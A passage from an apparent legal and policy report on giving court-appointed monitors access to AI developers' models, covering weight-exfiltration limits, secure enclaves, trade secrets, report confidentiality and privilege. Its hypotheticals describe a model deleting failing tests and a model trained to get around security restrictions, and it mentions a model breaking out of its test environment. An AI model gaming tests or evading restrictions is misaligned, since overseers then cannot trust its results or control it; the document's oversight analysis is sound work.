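Developers' descriptions of their security don't always correspond to a RAND level. Anthropic limits the data that can leave its systems, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). It also plans to have stronger security by the time its models reach its threshold for automated research, which suggests that it doesn't consider its present security sufficient for that stage. Neither the limits nor the plan establishes which level it meets. A developer that objects to a monitor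 on security grounds should have to tell the judge which level it claims and who has checked. One supervised visitor is a minor concern if hundreds of the developer's employees can copy the weights to their laptops.

### Limits on outgoing data

One defence against theft relies on the sheer size of the weights. If the invented developer stores each of its model's 1 trillion parameters in one byte, the weights take up 1 terabyte, or 10¹² bytes. Suppose that a hardware limit lets only 1 megabyte a second leave the data center. Copying the weights over the network would then take

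10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days.

At 100 megabytes a second, it would take 10,000 seconds, which is under three hours.

The delay gives the developer time to notice the theft. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed daily chance of detection, *p*, so a theft lasting *T* days goes undetected with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ. If *p* is 20%, a theft lasting 11.6 days succeeds about 8% of the time, and one lasting under three hours about 97% of the time.

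A thief could take the weights in less than 11.6 days by compressing them first. Brown and colleagues warn that compression can cut the time needed from months to days, so a developer has to set its limit well below what the simple division suggests. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) points out that the limit must also apply to every connection from every place where the weights are stored. Giving the monitor a private data line would create a gap, as would letting a visitor bring in a hard drive.

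*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for limits of this kind around the protected area that holds the weights. Because hardware enforces them, they still work if an attacker gets past every other defence without anyone noticing. The standard says the limits assume that the model is much larger than anything that legitimately has to leave the area.

That assumption fails for a page of research notes. A page of 3,000 characters is about 3,000 bytes, which would take three thousandths of a second to send at 1 megabyte a second. Making it take 11.6 days would mean slowing the connection to one character every five or six minutes, too slow for anyone to work. Yet that page might describe the one change to the training method that a rival wanted. The developer has to protect such secrets by limiting who reads them, because limiting the network can't stop a monitor from remembering what it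 has read.

A limit on outgoing data would partly protect bulk records. The invented developer's 20 million rollouts, at 20,000 tokens each and about four bytes per token, come to 1.6 terabytes, more than the weights. The limit would make it slow to steal the full set, which a competitor could use to train its own model, but it would not protect a few revealing examples. According to a summary by the research group MINT, Apollo Research has suggested combining such limits with machines the developer controls when evaluators need to read chains of thought in bulk.

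The limit could hinder a monitor's white-box work, because activations take up a lot of space. Suppose the invented model has 100 layers, each producing 30,000 two-byte numbers per token. Each token would then produce 6 megabytes of activations, and the activations for eight or nine rollouts would be as large as the weights. The monitor should therefore run its probes inside the protected area and take out only the scores. The SL5 standard recommends the same approach for any system that handles large volumes of data.

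A limit on outgoing data also slows the answers that ordinary users receive. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes compressing those answers before sending them. Text usually compresses much better than weights do, so a developer could tighten the limit and delay a thief more than its customers.

### Working on site, remotely or in an enclave

A court could choose between three main arrangements that give a monitor access to a model without custody, or combine them.

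| Arrangement | What the monitor can do | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised work on site, on company devices | Read code and documents, talk to staff, experiment on the model's internals | Taking files away, or a stranger logging in from elsewhere with stolen details | Remembering secrets; the developer can watch what the monitor investigates |
| Remote sessions on the developer's machines | Run long experiments from the monitor's own office, with its whole team | Quick copying of the weights, if there is a tight limit on outgoing data | Theft of login details; photographs of the screen; the developer can watch |
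| A secure enclave with remote attestation | Run agreed tests without showing them to the developer | Copying the weights, or reading the tests | Faults in the hardware or software; it doesn't replace interviews or open-ended searches |

METR and Redwood Research worked under the first arrangement at OpenAI in July and August 2026, with escorts and company devices. According to CNA, OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. The escorts and company devices protect weights and other files. A court could therefore relax the publication rules, which protect only information, without making the weights easier to steal.

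On-site work makes it hard to steal files, but an escort and a company laptop also let the developer see what the monitor is testing. Remote sessions have the same problem, because the tests run on the developer's machines. Remote sessions also depend on login details, and METR's March incident shows how long a stolen key can go unnoticed.

### Why the monitor needs secrets of its own

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, analyse this conflict with sets. Let P<sub>M</sub> be what the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R<sub>E</sub> what the evaluator needs from the owner. Let P<sub>E</sub> and R<sub>M</sub> be the same things with the roles reversed. The two sides have a mutual privacy problem if

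P<sub>M</sub> ∩ R<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅ and P<sub>E</sub> ∩ R<sub>M</sub> ≠ ∅,

which means that each side needs something the other wants to keep secret. For example, the evaluator may need to experiment on weights that the developer won't hand over. The developer may want to inspect the evaluator's code, to make sure that it doesn't copy the weights, while the evaluator wants to keep its test questions secret.

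Evaluators have several reasons to keep their tests private from developers. Leaked questions can end up in training data and spoil the test, and questions about cyberattacks or weapons can be dangerous themselves. A developer that knows how the evaluator scores answers can also train its model to satisfy the scoring method. Bucknall and colleagues mention that OpenAI's o3 was not tested on the ARC-AGI benchmark's most secret questions because the company would have seen them. They found that proposals for secure testing rarely consider the evaluator's privacy. A monitor should care about this privacy more than most evaluators do, because it has less reason to trust the developer.

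### How an enclave keeps both sides' secrets

A secure enclave protects data by encrypting everything it holds in memory. The manufacturer also builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to make a key for signing messages. Others can check the signatures against the manufacturer's published certificates.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how a developer and an evaluator can use this hardware together:

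1. One side starts the enclave on rented hardware. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off but no other privilege.
2. As the software loads, the enclave calculates a hash of each layer and signs the results. This is the basis of remote attestation.
3. Each side checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of software it trusts. It also sends a fresh random number that the signed report must include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.
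4. If everything matches, the developer sends in the weights and the code that runs them. The evaluator sends in the tests and the code that scores them. Both use encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out passages that contain trade secrets, but the software must confirm that those passages use only basic operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
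6. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the tests and gives the results to whichever side they agreed on beforehand. It then shuts down and destroys the key to its memory.

The fifth step is the difficult one because attestation proves which program is running but not that the program is harmless. If an evaluator approves the developer's code without reading it, the code might contain a hidden instruction to send out the test questions. The agreed list of operations is meant to rule this out because, in theory, even a secret algorithm consists of ordinary steps, such as adding and multiplying, that reveal nothing by themselves.

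### What the pilots have shown

In 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI institute ran the first trial of the method, using GPT-2 and a small public dataset. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial did not meet the main goal, because neither side had put a real secret into the enclave.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its smaller models, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested it on safety prompts that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own prompts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts. AVERI gave Google a confidential report,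 according to MINT, and nobody published a safety score. The pilot is evidence that double-blind evaluation can work with a commercial model, but the public learned nothing from it about how safe that model is.

The pilot also fell short of the full design. Trask and colleagues report that rewriting Gemini's code to use only open components would have taken too much engineering, so some of the code remained closed, and neither inspection nor the agreed list covered all of it. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical copy, which is the best way to confirm which software a hash identifies.

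The most serious weakness for a monitor was that Google was both the developer and the cloud provider in the pilot, and its own services signed and verified the attestation report. An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer work together to break it. This arrangement may be good enough for a voluntary test of a small model, but a monitor with reason to distrust a developer should use another company's cloud and verify the attestation itself. It would still have to trust the chip manufacturer, because the lowest layers of software on the chip are closed.

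The model's size is another obstacle. The pilot used a single accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the invented model would need at least 13 of these just to hold its weights. The accelerators would have to work as one enclave, with encrypted connections between them, which Trask and colleagues describe as the next milestone. They estimate that the encryption takes less than 5% of the computing. Most of the delay came from legal agreements and code review.

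A court would have to shorten that delay, because the sixth step lets a developer block a test it doesn't like by repeatedly finding fault with the code. The court's order could set a deadline of a few days for objections and appoint a neutral engineer to settle them.

The enclave should also compute the fingerprint of the weights it receives, so that the monitor can check them against the version in use. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, presents a prototype that lets users verify that the model they are using complies with an audit, even if the developer and the auditor distrust each other.

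The same idea could protect some of the methods that limits on outgoing data cannot. EleutherAI and OpenMined have demonstrated a way for outsiders to query a private training dataset without seeing the data. A monitor could use such a system to check whether the developer had trained on the monitor's test questions, without seeing the rest of the dataset.

For now, enclaves are best suited to tests that a monitor repeats on every checkpoint, because the monitor and the developer can review the code once and reuse it. They work poorly for investigations where each result leads to a new experiment, since every new program would need approval. A monitor would do better to do that work on site, even though the developer may see what it is looking for.

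## Trade secrets and control over what a monitor publishes

Security controls can stop a monitor from taking the weights, but not from remembering a training method or describing it in a report. Developers therefore rely on trade-secret law and on the confidentiality terms of the contract or order that gives the monitor access.

### What counts as a trade secret

The federal definition of a trade secret, in section 1839 of title 18 of the United States Code, covers almost any business, scientific or technical information, including methods, processes and code, if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have independent economic value because people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily discover it by proper means, such as reverse engineering.

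| Information | Why secrecy gives it value | What would weaken the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A rival could run the model without paying to train it | The developer publishes them, or lets staff copy them freely |
| Training recipe | A rival could skip months of failed experiments | The steps are well known, though a new combination of known steps can still qualify |
| Reward code | A rival could teach its own model the same skills | Any competent engineer would have written the same scorer |
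| Unfavourable test results | A rival could avoid a method that failed | The result only embarrasses the developer, or anyone can repeat the test |

The weights of a closed model easily qualify as trade secrets, but bad test results are harder to classify. Suppose the developer in the example finds that its model deletes failing tests in 3% of repair jobs. A rival could not use that figure to build anything. The developer might argue that a rival could quote it to customers, but by that reasoning any hidden defect in any product would be a trade secret.

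The trade secret claim is stronger if the result also shows which reward scheme produced the cheating, because a rival could then avoid the same mistake. It is also stronger for a model the company uses only internally, because nobody outside can test it. Customers can test a model on sale and find the 3% themselves.

### Telling a monitor in confidence

A trade secret can stay protected after its owner shares it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court explained that owners lose their rights in a trade secret when they disclose it to people who have no obligation to keep it confidential. A monitor that has accepted such an obligation is in much the same position as the developer's employees and cloud providers, who also know some of the developer's secrets.

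Protecting trade secrets is therefore a good reason to require confidentiality but a weak reason to refuse access. The main dispute is over what the monitor writes in its reports and what its staff do if they later take jobs with a rival.

An evaluator can do a lot to prevent leaks. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that new staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR warns staff against betting on public prediction markets about subjects they may have inside knowledge of. For each evaluation, it makes a copy of its analysis code that only the people on that project can open. Staff must base any comments about a developer on public information. A monitor could adopt that last rule for conversation, but its reports would need an exemption.

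Evaluators' future employment is harder to control. Reuters reported in October 2026 that AI companies feared embedded evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Applying that bar to whole organisations would exclude METR, one of the most experienced evaluators, because it has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Applying it only to individuals would do much less harm.

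A court could also require a monitor's staff to wait, perhaps a year, before joining another frontier developer, but the order would have to say so explicitly. Under the federal trade-secret statute, a judge can't keep people out of a job merely because of what they know. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered, voids most contracts that stop people from working for a competitor, so someone might challenge the waiting period even if a court had approved it.

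The same statute protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It covers indirect disclosure to an official, which might include telling a monitor. Employees shouldn't have to risk their careers on that reading, so the order can give them the same protection when they speak to the monitor.

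### Reports to prosecutors and reports to judges

The monitor, the court or prosecutor it reports to, and the public need different amounts of detail. The monitor has to see a secret to judge whether it matters. The court or prosecutor needs enough detail to decide whether the developer has kept its promises. The public needs to know whether the developer's claims were true, which rarely requires the details of a method. But a report written for a court or prosecutor can still become public, and the rules on disclosure depend on which of them receives it.

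HSBC, the British bank, signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement in 2012 over its weak controls on money laundering and its dealings with sanctioned countries. The agreement provided for a monitor whose reports would stay confidential. Second Circuit Criminal Law Blog's *Second Circuit Denies Public Access to Monitor's Reports on Separation-of-Powers Grounds* recounts how one report was nearly made public. The trial judge claimed the power to supervise the agreement and ordered the government to file the monitor's annual report with the court. In it, the monitor praised HSBC's efforts but called some of the progress "too slow". A member of the public wrote that the report might bear on his own complaint against the bank, and the judge ordered its release with some redactions.

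In *United States v. HSBC* (2017), the Second Circuit reversed that order. The public has a constitutional right to see judicial documents, meaning those that are relevant to the work of a court. This report was meant to help prosecutors decide whether to pursue charges, which is their decision. The appeals court considered three ways in which the report might have been relevant to the judge's work:

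- The judge had no standing power to supervise the agreement unless someone showed misconduct by the prosecutors.
- The judge did have to approve the delay in bringing HSBC to trial, but only had to check that the agreement was genuine.
- The report might matter later if the government moved to drop the charges or alleged a breach, but neither had happened.

Judge Rosemary Pooler agreed that this was the law but disliked the result. She wrote that the government acts as "prosecutor, jury, and judge" in these cases, and she asked Congress to restore some balance.

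The court distinguished two earlier cases, about union corruption and county jails, in which it had treated similar reports as judicial documents, because the settlements in those cases expressly gave the court a role. Who can read an AI monitor's reports therefore depends largely on the choice of legal instrument. The public might never see reports made under a deferred prosecution agreement. It would have a much stronger claim to see them under a federal injunction or a court-supervised settlement, and the developer would have to justify keeping particular passages secret. California's suit against OpenAI asks for an injunction, but state courts have their own rules on sealing.

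Secrecy in the HSBC case also had a practical purpose, because a precise account of the bank's weaknesses would have helped money launderers. A report on the weaknesses in a developer's monitoring system could similarly help people exploit them, and it could also teach later models about them if it ended up in their training data.

### Requests under the Freedom of Information Act

The public can sometimes obtain a monitor's report even if no court has it, because the Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records held by a federal agency, subject to exemptions. Inside Government Contracts, a law firm's blog, describes a case that tested those exemptions. Siemens, the German engineering company, pleaded guilty in 2008 after a bribery investigation and accepted a monitor, Theodor Waigel, for four years. In 2013, a journalism nonprofit called 100Reporters asked the Justice Department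 for Waigel's work plans, his reports and many other records. The department released about 500 pages and withheld about 4,300.

In *100Reporters v. Department of Justice* (2018), a judge read a sample of the disputed documents in private and ruled that the department had withheld too much. The exemptions did not cover Waigel's final work plans, the parts of his annual reports on industry best practice and past bribery decisions, or parts of the exhibits. When only part of a document was exempt, the department had to release whatever non-exempt material it could reasonably separate.

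A final work plan for monitoring an AI developer might list the tests the monitor intended to run, and a developer that read it early could prepare its model for them. This law poses little risk of that, since five years passed between the request and the ruling. The same delay makes the law of little use to anyone who wants to know, before a model is released, whether it is safe.

A year later, the Supreme Court made it easier to withhold business information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a South Dakota newspaper wanted to know how much each grocery store received in food-stamp payments. The Act exempts "confidential" commercial information, and since 1974 many courts had treated information as confidential only if its release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm. The Court rejected this requirement and held that such information is confidential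 at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It left open whether the assurance is always necessary. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for three justices, would still have required some genuine harm to the owner's business.

The change makes a large difference for the 3% figure. Before 2019, the developer would have had to explain how releasing it would help a competitor. Now the developer could argue that it had always kept such results private and that the government had promised to do the same. The exemption also covers commercial information, so the weakness of the developer's trade-secret claim might not matter.

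Under a 2016 amendment, however, an agency can generally use the exemption to withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids the release. *Argus Leader* did not change the other exemptions, such as the one for the government's internal deliberations. The Act binds only federal agencies, so California's own records law would apply to reports a monitor sends to the state's attorney general.

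A blanket promise of confidentiality in the order or settlement would give the developer the assurance described in *Argus Leader* for every document it supplied. The drafters could instead promise confidentiality only for named categories, such as weights and reward code, and require a public version of each report.

Inside Government Contracts advises companies to let a monitor read documents without keeping copies, because the Act applies only to documents the government possesses. It also suggests asking the monitor to give notice before quoting a company document in a report. Notice is harmless if it comes with a short deadline. Refusing copies is sensible for weights and other highly sensitive files, but it leaves prosecutors who doubt the monitor's conclusion with no evidence to examine. The monitor could keep a hash of every file it relied on, and an order could require the developer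 to preserve the originals.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect confidentiality and protect trade secrets and confidential business information, expressly including source code. Authorities may ask only for data that is strictly necessary to assess the risk and exercise their powers, and they must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it. There is an exception for cases covered by Article 5 of the EU's trade-secrets directive, such as revealing misconduct to protect the general public interest. Article 78 doesn't give outsiders a right to read an evaluation, but it doesn't seem to prevent the Commission from publishing a conclusion that reveals no secrets.

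### The dispute over editorial control in October 2026

Evaluators work without a court order, so they have to negotiate what they can publish. METR did its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and it doesn't regard the tests as audits.

By September 2026, the companies were promising much more. Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control, according to two people familiar with the negotiations who spoke to Reuters. A contract that Reuters saw could bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

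Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

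These replies only partly resolve the dispute. A right to approve reports is editorial control, even if it is temporary. A right to redact confidential information can come close to editorial control if the company also decides what is confidential. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what a company considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with the evidence about a model's risks, and that this leads to arguments and redactions.

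Anthropic's terms had become more generous by 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, is in this tier. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. The top tier, which only METR has used so far, combines similar publication rights with employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

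According to the same account, customer data, privileged information and model architecture remain off limits to METR. An earlier story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, lists these as subjects for redaction, but limits the architecture item to "certain" details. The difference matters because an evaluator can base its conclusions on a fact redacted from its published report, but not on a fact it never saw. Some models, for example, use only part of their parameters for each token. Without knowing how large that part is, a monitor couldn't calculate how much compute the declared training run should have needed, and so couldn't tell whether the compute recorded in the ledger was enough for a hidden run as well.

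### Redactions and company attestation

Some redactions have concealed little. METR (2025) found the cuts to Anthropic's first sabotage report justified on balance. Lucas Sato of METR listed what was missing from its public report on GPT-5: some details of an assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said none of these omissions had affected METR's conclusions. Such a list reveals almost nothing confidential and lets readers judge whether the omissions could matter.

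OpenAI had wider powers over the report on the Hugging Face attack. The investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work at a high level, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information, as METR (2026) explains. The two sides agreed on how to describe each redaction, and the investigators stated at the top of the report whether they thought anything important was missing. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They told Reuters that they stood by their findings, but that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents had influenced some of their judgment calls.

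A monitor should feel less of this pressure because the developer can't simply decline to have it back. Some pressure would remain, though, because companies often propose the candidates, and the next company might leave a monitor known for harsh public reports off its list.

Apollo Research accepted a more detailed set of terms in November 2026, which thezvi quotes. It will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even when that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them.

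The ban on redacting a finding for being unfavourable is right in principle but hard to enforce. Evidence of a fault in an unreleased model will nearly always also be confidential, which gives OpenAI another ground for redacting it. It would help if OpenAI had to state its reason for each redaction and a neutral person could overrule OpenAI.

Apollo usually needs formal confirmation from OpenAI, called company attestation, before it publishes what staff tell it informally. This is unrelated to the remote attestation of secure enclaves. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

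There is a reasonable case for requiring attestation. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo over lunch that the team skipped a safety test in May. The engineer may have misremembered, or may not know that another team ran it. Asking the company to confirm the story protects readers from rumours and the company from embarrassment. But OpenAI can refuse to confirm something true. Readers would then learn that Apollo had asked about testing in May, and would have to guess whether OpenAI was protecting a trade secret or hiding a lapse. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed argue that this structure makes it easy for the company to hide things.

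A monitor needs attestation much less. It could ask for the May test records and report if they don't exist. It should also be free to pass the engineer's account, marked as unconfirmed, to the court or prosecutor, since either can question witnesses itself. The developer's confirmation would then matter only for the public version, and the order could set a deadline after which the monitor may publish that the developer neither confirmed nor denied the point.

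### What courts do with source code

Courts have long had to let one company's lawyers read another company's secrets. The federal court for Northern California publishes a model protective order for patent and trade-secret cases. Under this order, the owner of source code makes the code available in a secured room, on a secured computer with no internet connection. The other side's representatives can't copy the code but can request paper printouts of limited portions that they reasonably need for court filings or expert reports. The owner may watch the representatives, but only to make sure they don't record or transmit anything.

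Under the model order, a side that wants to show highly confidential material to an outside expert must also first identify the expert and disclose the expert's recent employers and clients, and the material's owner can object. The expert can't be a current or past employee of a party or a party's competitor, and can't be expecting to become one. If the two sides disagree about whether something is confidential, the side that wants secrecy has to persuade the judge.

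Lawyers have adapted these rules to AI. In 2024, authors who were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement agreed on a procedure for inspecting its training data. Their representatives would sign a confidentiality agreement, then read the data at OpenAI's San Francisco office on a secured computer without internet access. They couldn't bring phones or cameras into the room.

In a separate suit, the *New York Times* searched OpenAI's training data on virtual machines that OpenAI had provided. In November 2024, the newspaper's lawyers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased some of their search results. OpenAI recovered most of the data, but not the folder structure or some of the file names, and the lawyers said they had to redo a week of work. They said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI denied losing evidence and blamed a settings change the newspaper had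 requested. A monitor that works on the developer's machines should keep an encrypted copy of its notes and results on a disk that the developer can't alter.

A monitor could borrow most of the model order: the advance check on experts, the limited printouts, the restriction on why the owner may watch the review, and the rule that the side claiming secrecy must prove its case. The ban on past employees would need an exception, because many people who understand frontier training learned it at a frontier developer. The secured computer would also be inadequate, because a monitor has to run the code, search millions of rollouts and follow up whatever it finds, whereas lawyers usually read source code to find evidence for a claim they have already made.

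### When a secret method is also the cause of the danger

All these rules are hardest to apply when a fact is both a valuable secret and a safety finding. If an investigator traces misbehavior to a particular reinforcement-learning run, as METR has proposed, the explanation will often describe how the developer trains its models.

Suppose that the hypothetical developer gives its model a small extra reward for carrying on after an action fails. This raises the model's success rate on long tasks from 40% to 60%. But the model doesn't distinguish a request blocked by a security system from any other failed action, so it also learns to get around restrictions, and does so in 2% of tasks, up from 0.1%. The monitor confirms the cause by training two small models, one with the extra reward and one without. The use of this reward easily qualifies as a trade secret, but nobody can fully explain the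 behavior without mentioning it.

The monitor could describe its finding in more or less detail:

| What the monitor writes | What other developers could do with it | What a rival would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Something in training taught the model to get round restrictions | Very little | Nothing about the method |
| A reward for carrying on after failed actions taught it to do so | Check their own rewards for the same fault | That the developer tried such a reward, but not the formula or the gain |
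| The formula, the size of the reward and its effect on performance | Reproduce the fault and test a repair | The whole method |

The court or prosecutor should receive the fullest version, under seal, because it has to judge whether the proposed remedy would work. The public should probably get the middle version, which names the cause but leaves out the 20-point gain that makes the method worth copying.

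The developer could object that the middle version still gives away the idea, since rivals would guess that the developer kept the reward because it helps. That is a real loss, but it is smaller if several rivals already use similar rewards. The warning is also more urgent in that case, because more models have the fault. Before deciding, the authority could ask the other developers in confidence whether they use such rewards.

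Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI could ask for a fact like this one to be redacted, and Apollo could say only how the gap affected its conclusions. At Anthropic, METR could also publicly question the redaction, but it couldn't reveal the cause. The order should authorise a monitor in advance to publish the middle version, since federal trade-secret law has no general exception that lets someone publish a secret because it is dangerous. The developer could have five working days to object to particular words. The monitor would publish the rest in the meantime, and a judge or special master would rule on the disputed words. None of this should delay the sealed version, because whoever has the power to stop the training run needs the full explanation while it is still going on.

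## Attorney-client privilege and work product

A trade secret can keep its legal protection when a developer shares it with a monitor that has promised confidentiality. Legal privilege is easier to lose, because a developer that shows a monitor its lawyers' advice may have to show the same advice to anyone who later sues. Standard monitor agreements therefore let the developer withhold privileged material. How much information this keeps from the monitor depends on how much of the developer's safety work its lawyers can bring under privilege.

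### What the two protections cover

Attorney-client privilege protects a communication between a client and a lawyer if they meant it to be confidential, kept it confidential, and made it to get or give legal advice. *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Stein, 2026), a federal ruling in New York, applied this test to an AI developer's discussions with its lawyers.

Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, *Attorney-Client Privilege and Work Product; Limitations on Waiver*, defines work product as material prepared because of expected litigation. A consultant or an engineer can prepare it as well as a lawyer, so it can include tests that the privilege would never cover. But the protection is weaker than the privilege, because the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure let an opponent obtain work product by showing a substantial need for it and no way to get the equivalent without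 undue hardship. Even then, the judge has to protect the lawyers' opinions and theories.

The leading case on attorney-client privilege for companies is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). In 1976, accountants discovered that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug company, had paid government officials to win business. Upjohn's chief lawyer sent questionnaires to managers abroad, and he and outside lawyers interviewed them and others. The tax authorities demanded the answers and the interview notes. The Supreme Court rejected a lower court's rule that the privilege covered only executives senior enough to act on the lawyers' advice, because junior employees often have the information a lawyer needs. If an AI developer's lawyers ask an engineer what went wrong in training, the engineer's answers can therefore be privileged.

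The Supreme Court held that the privilege covers communications and not the underlying facts, so it doesn't protect what the engineer knows. A client may refuse to disclose what she told her lawyer, but she can't withhold a fact just because she told it to her lawyer. In that case, the tax authorities had a list of the employees involved and had already interviewed about 25 of them.

Facts aren't privileged, but that doesn't give a monitor access to a lawyer's notes. In a 2025 case, a former deputy sheriff cited *Upjohn*'s passage about facts when she asked for the notes of a lawyer who had investigated her complaint. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) treats this as a misreading. A monitor could ask an engineer whether the model deleted failing tests, and could read the rollouts where it did so, but couldn't demand a lawyer's memo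 of a conversation with the same engineer.

### Four examples from a developer's files

Most of a developer's records are easy to classify, but a lawyer's involvement can make an ordinary safety record look privileged. The table gives the probable classification of four such records.

| Record | Probable result | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| A safety test that engineers run before every release | Neither protection applies | Very little; sending the results to a lawyer later doesn't make them privileged |
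| The same test, ordered by counsel after an incident | Unprotected if the developer would have run it anyway | Counsel designs a different test to prepare a defence |
| A memo recommending release, copied to a lawyer | Unprotected, except for passages that ask for or give legal advice | The memo's main purpose is to get legal advice |
| A chat in which counsel and researchers discuss deleting data | Requests for legal advice and the replies are privileged; talk about storage costs is not | Somebody uses the lawyer's help to commit or conceal a crime or fraud |

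The release memo is probably the most common of the four. Suppose a product manager sends it to six people, including the general counsel, who replies that a planned claim about the model's safety could breach consumer law. The developer can redact the reply but must still hand over the memo. If the general counsel replies only that the launch should wait until customers are back from holiday, that is business advice, and privilege doesn't cover it even though it came from a lawyer.

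Many messages mix legal advice with technical discussion. The federal appeals court that covers California treats such a message as privileged if its primary purpose was legal advice. That purpose is open to dispute when one paragraph discusses both a failed test and the company's legal exposure. The developer's lawyers will be the first to decide which purpose was primary, and they have a strong incentive to favor their client.

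### The Capital One breach report

The second example in the table resembles a dispute over a data breach at Capital One, an American bank. In July 2019 the bank discovered that someone had taken personal information about roughly 106 million people in the United States and Canada. The next day it hired a law firm, which engaged Mandiant, a cybersecurity company, to find out how the intruder got in. Customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report, which Capital One claimed was work product.

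The court applied a two-part test: whether litigation was a real likelihood when Mandiant prepared the report, and whether Mandiant would have written essentially the same report anyway. Litigation was clearly likely, but Capital One failed the second part because it already had a contract with Mandiant for the same services, signed in January 2019. The law firm's letter changed who directed the work and who received the report first, but not the work itself.

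In a May 2020 ruling, the magistrate judge also held the report's funding and distribution against Capital One. According to the law firm Severson, which reproduces much of the ruling, the bank first paid Mandiant from a retainer it had classed as a "business-critical" expense and moved the costs to its legal budget only in December. The report went to about fifty employees, four regulators and the bank's accountants, and the bank didn't explain why each of them needed it.

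A district judge upheld the ruling a month later. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020), Capital One had objected that companies would avoid hiring investigators in advance, or would have to hire unfamiliar ones after a breach. The judge answered that a company could use different vendors, different scopes of work or different teams for its legal and business investigations.

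This reasoning helps a monitor seeking test results. Suppose the invented developer's safety plan calls for a test of tool misuse after every serious incident. If counsel orders the test but the usual engineers run it with the usual budget, a court following *Capital One* would probably require the developer to produce the results. The developer would have a better claim to protection if counsel hired separate experts to determine whether its agent could have caused the damage at issue in a particular lawsuit.

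But the ruling came from one federal trial court in Virginia, and similar facts have led to different results elsewhere. In a California case about a breach at Experian, the credit-reporting company, the court used much the same test and protected Mandiant's report. Outside counsel had hired Mandiant after the breach, and Experian's own incident-response team had not received the full report.

The Experian result creates a problem for safety. A report on why a model broke out of its test environment is most useful to the engineers who have to fix the fault, but sharing it with them weakens the claim that it was prepared for litigation. Sullivan & Cromwell advised companies to limit circulation outside the legal department and to consider whether they needed a written report at all. That may be sound advice for defending a lawsuit, but at an AI developer it could leave both the monitor and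 the engineers without a usable account of the incident.

### OpenAI's deleted datasets

The chat about deleting data has a close counterpart in the copyright litigation against OpenAI. In 2018 an employee downloaded pirated books from the website Library Genesis. OpenAI turned them into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, which it used to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It deleted both datasets in mid-2022, and authors who later sued wanted to know why.

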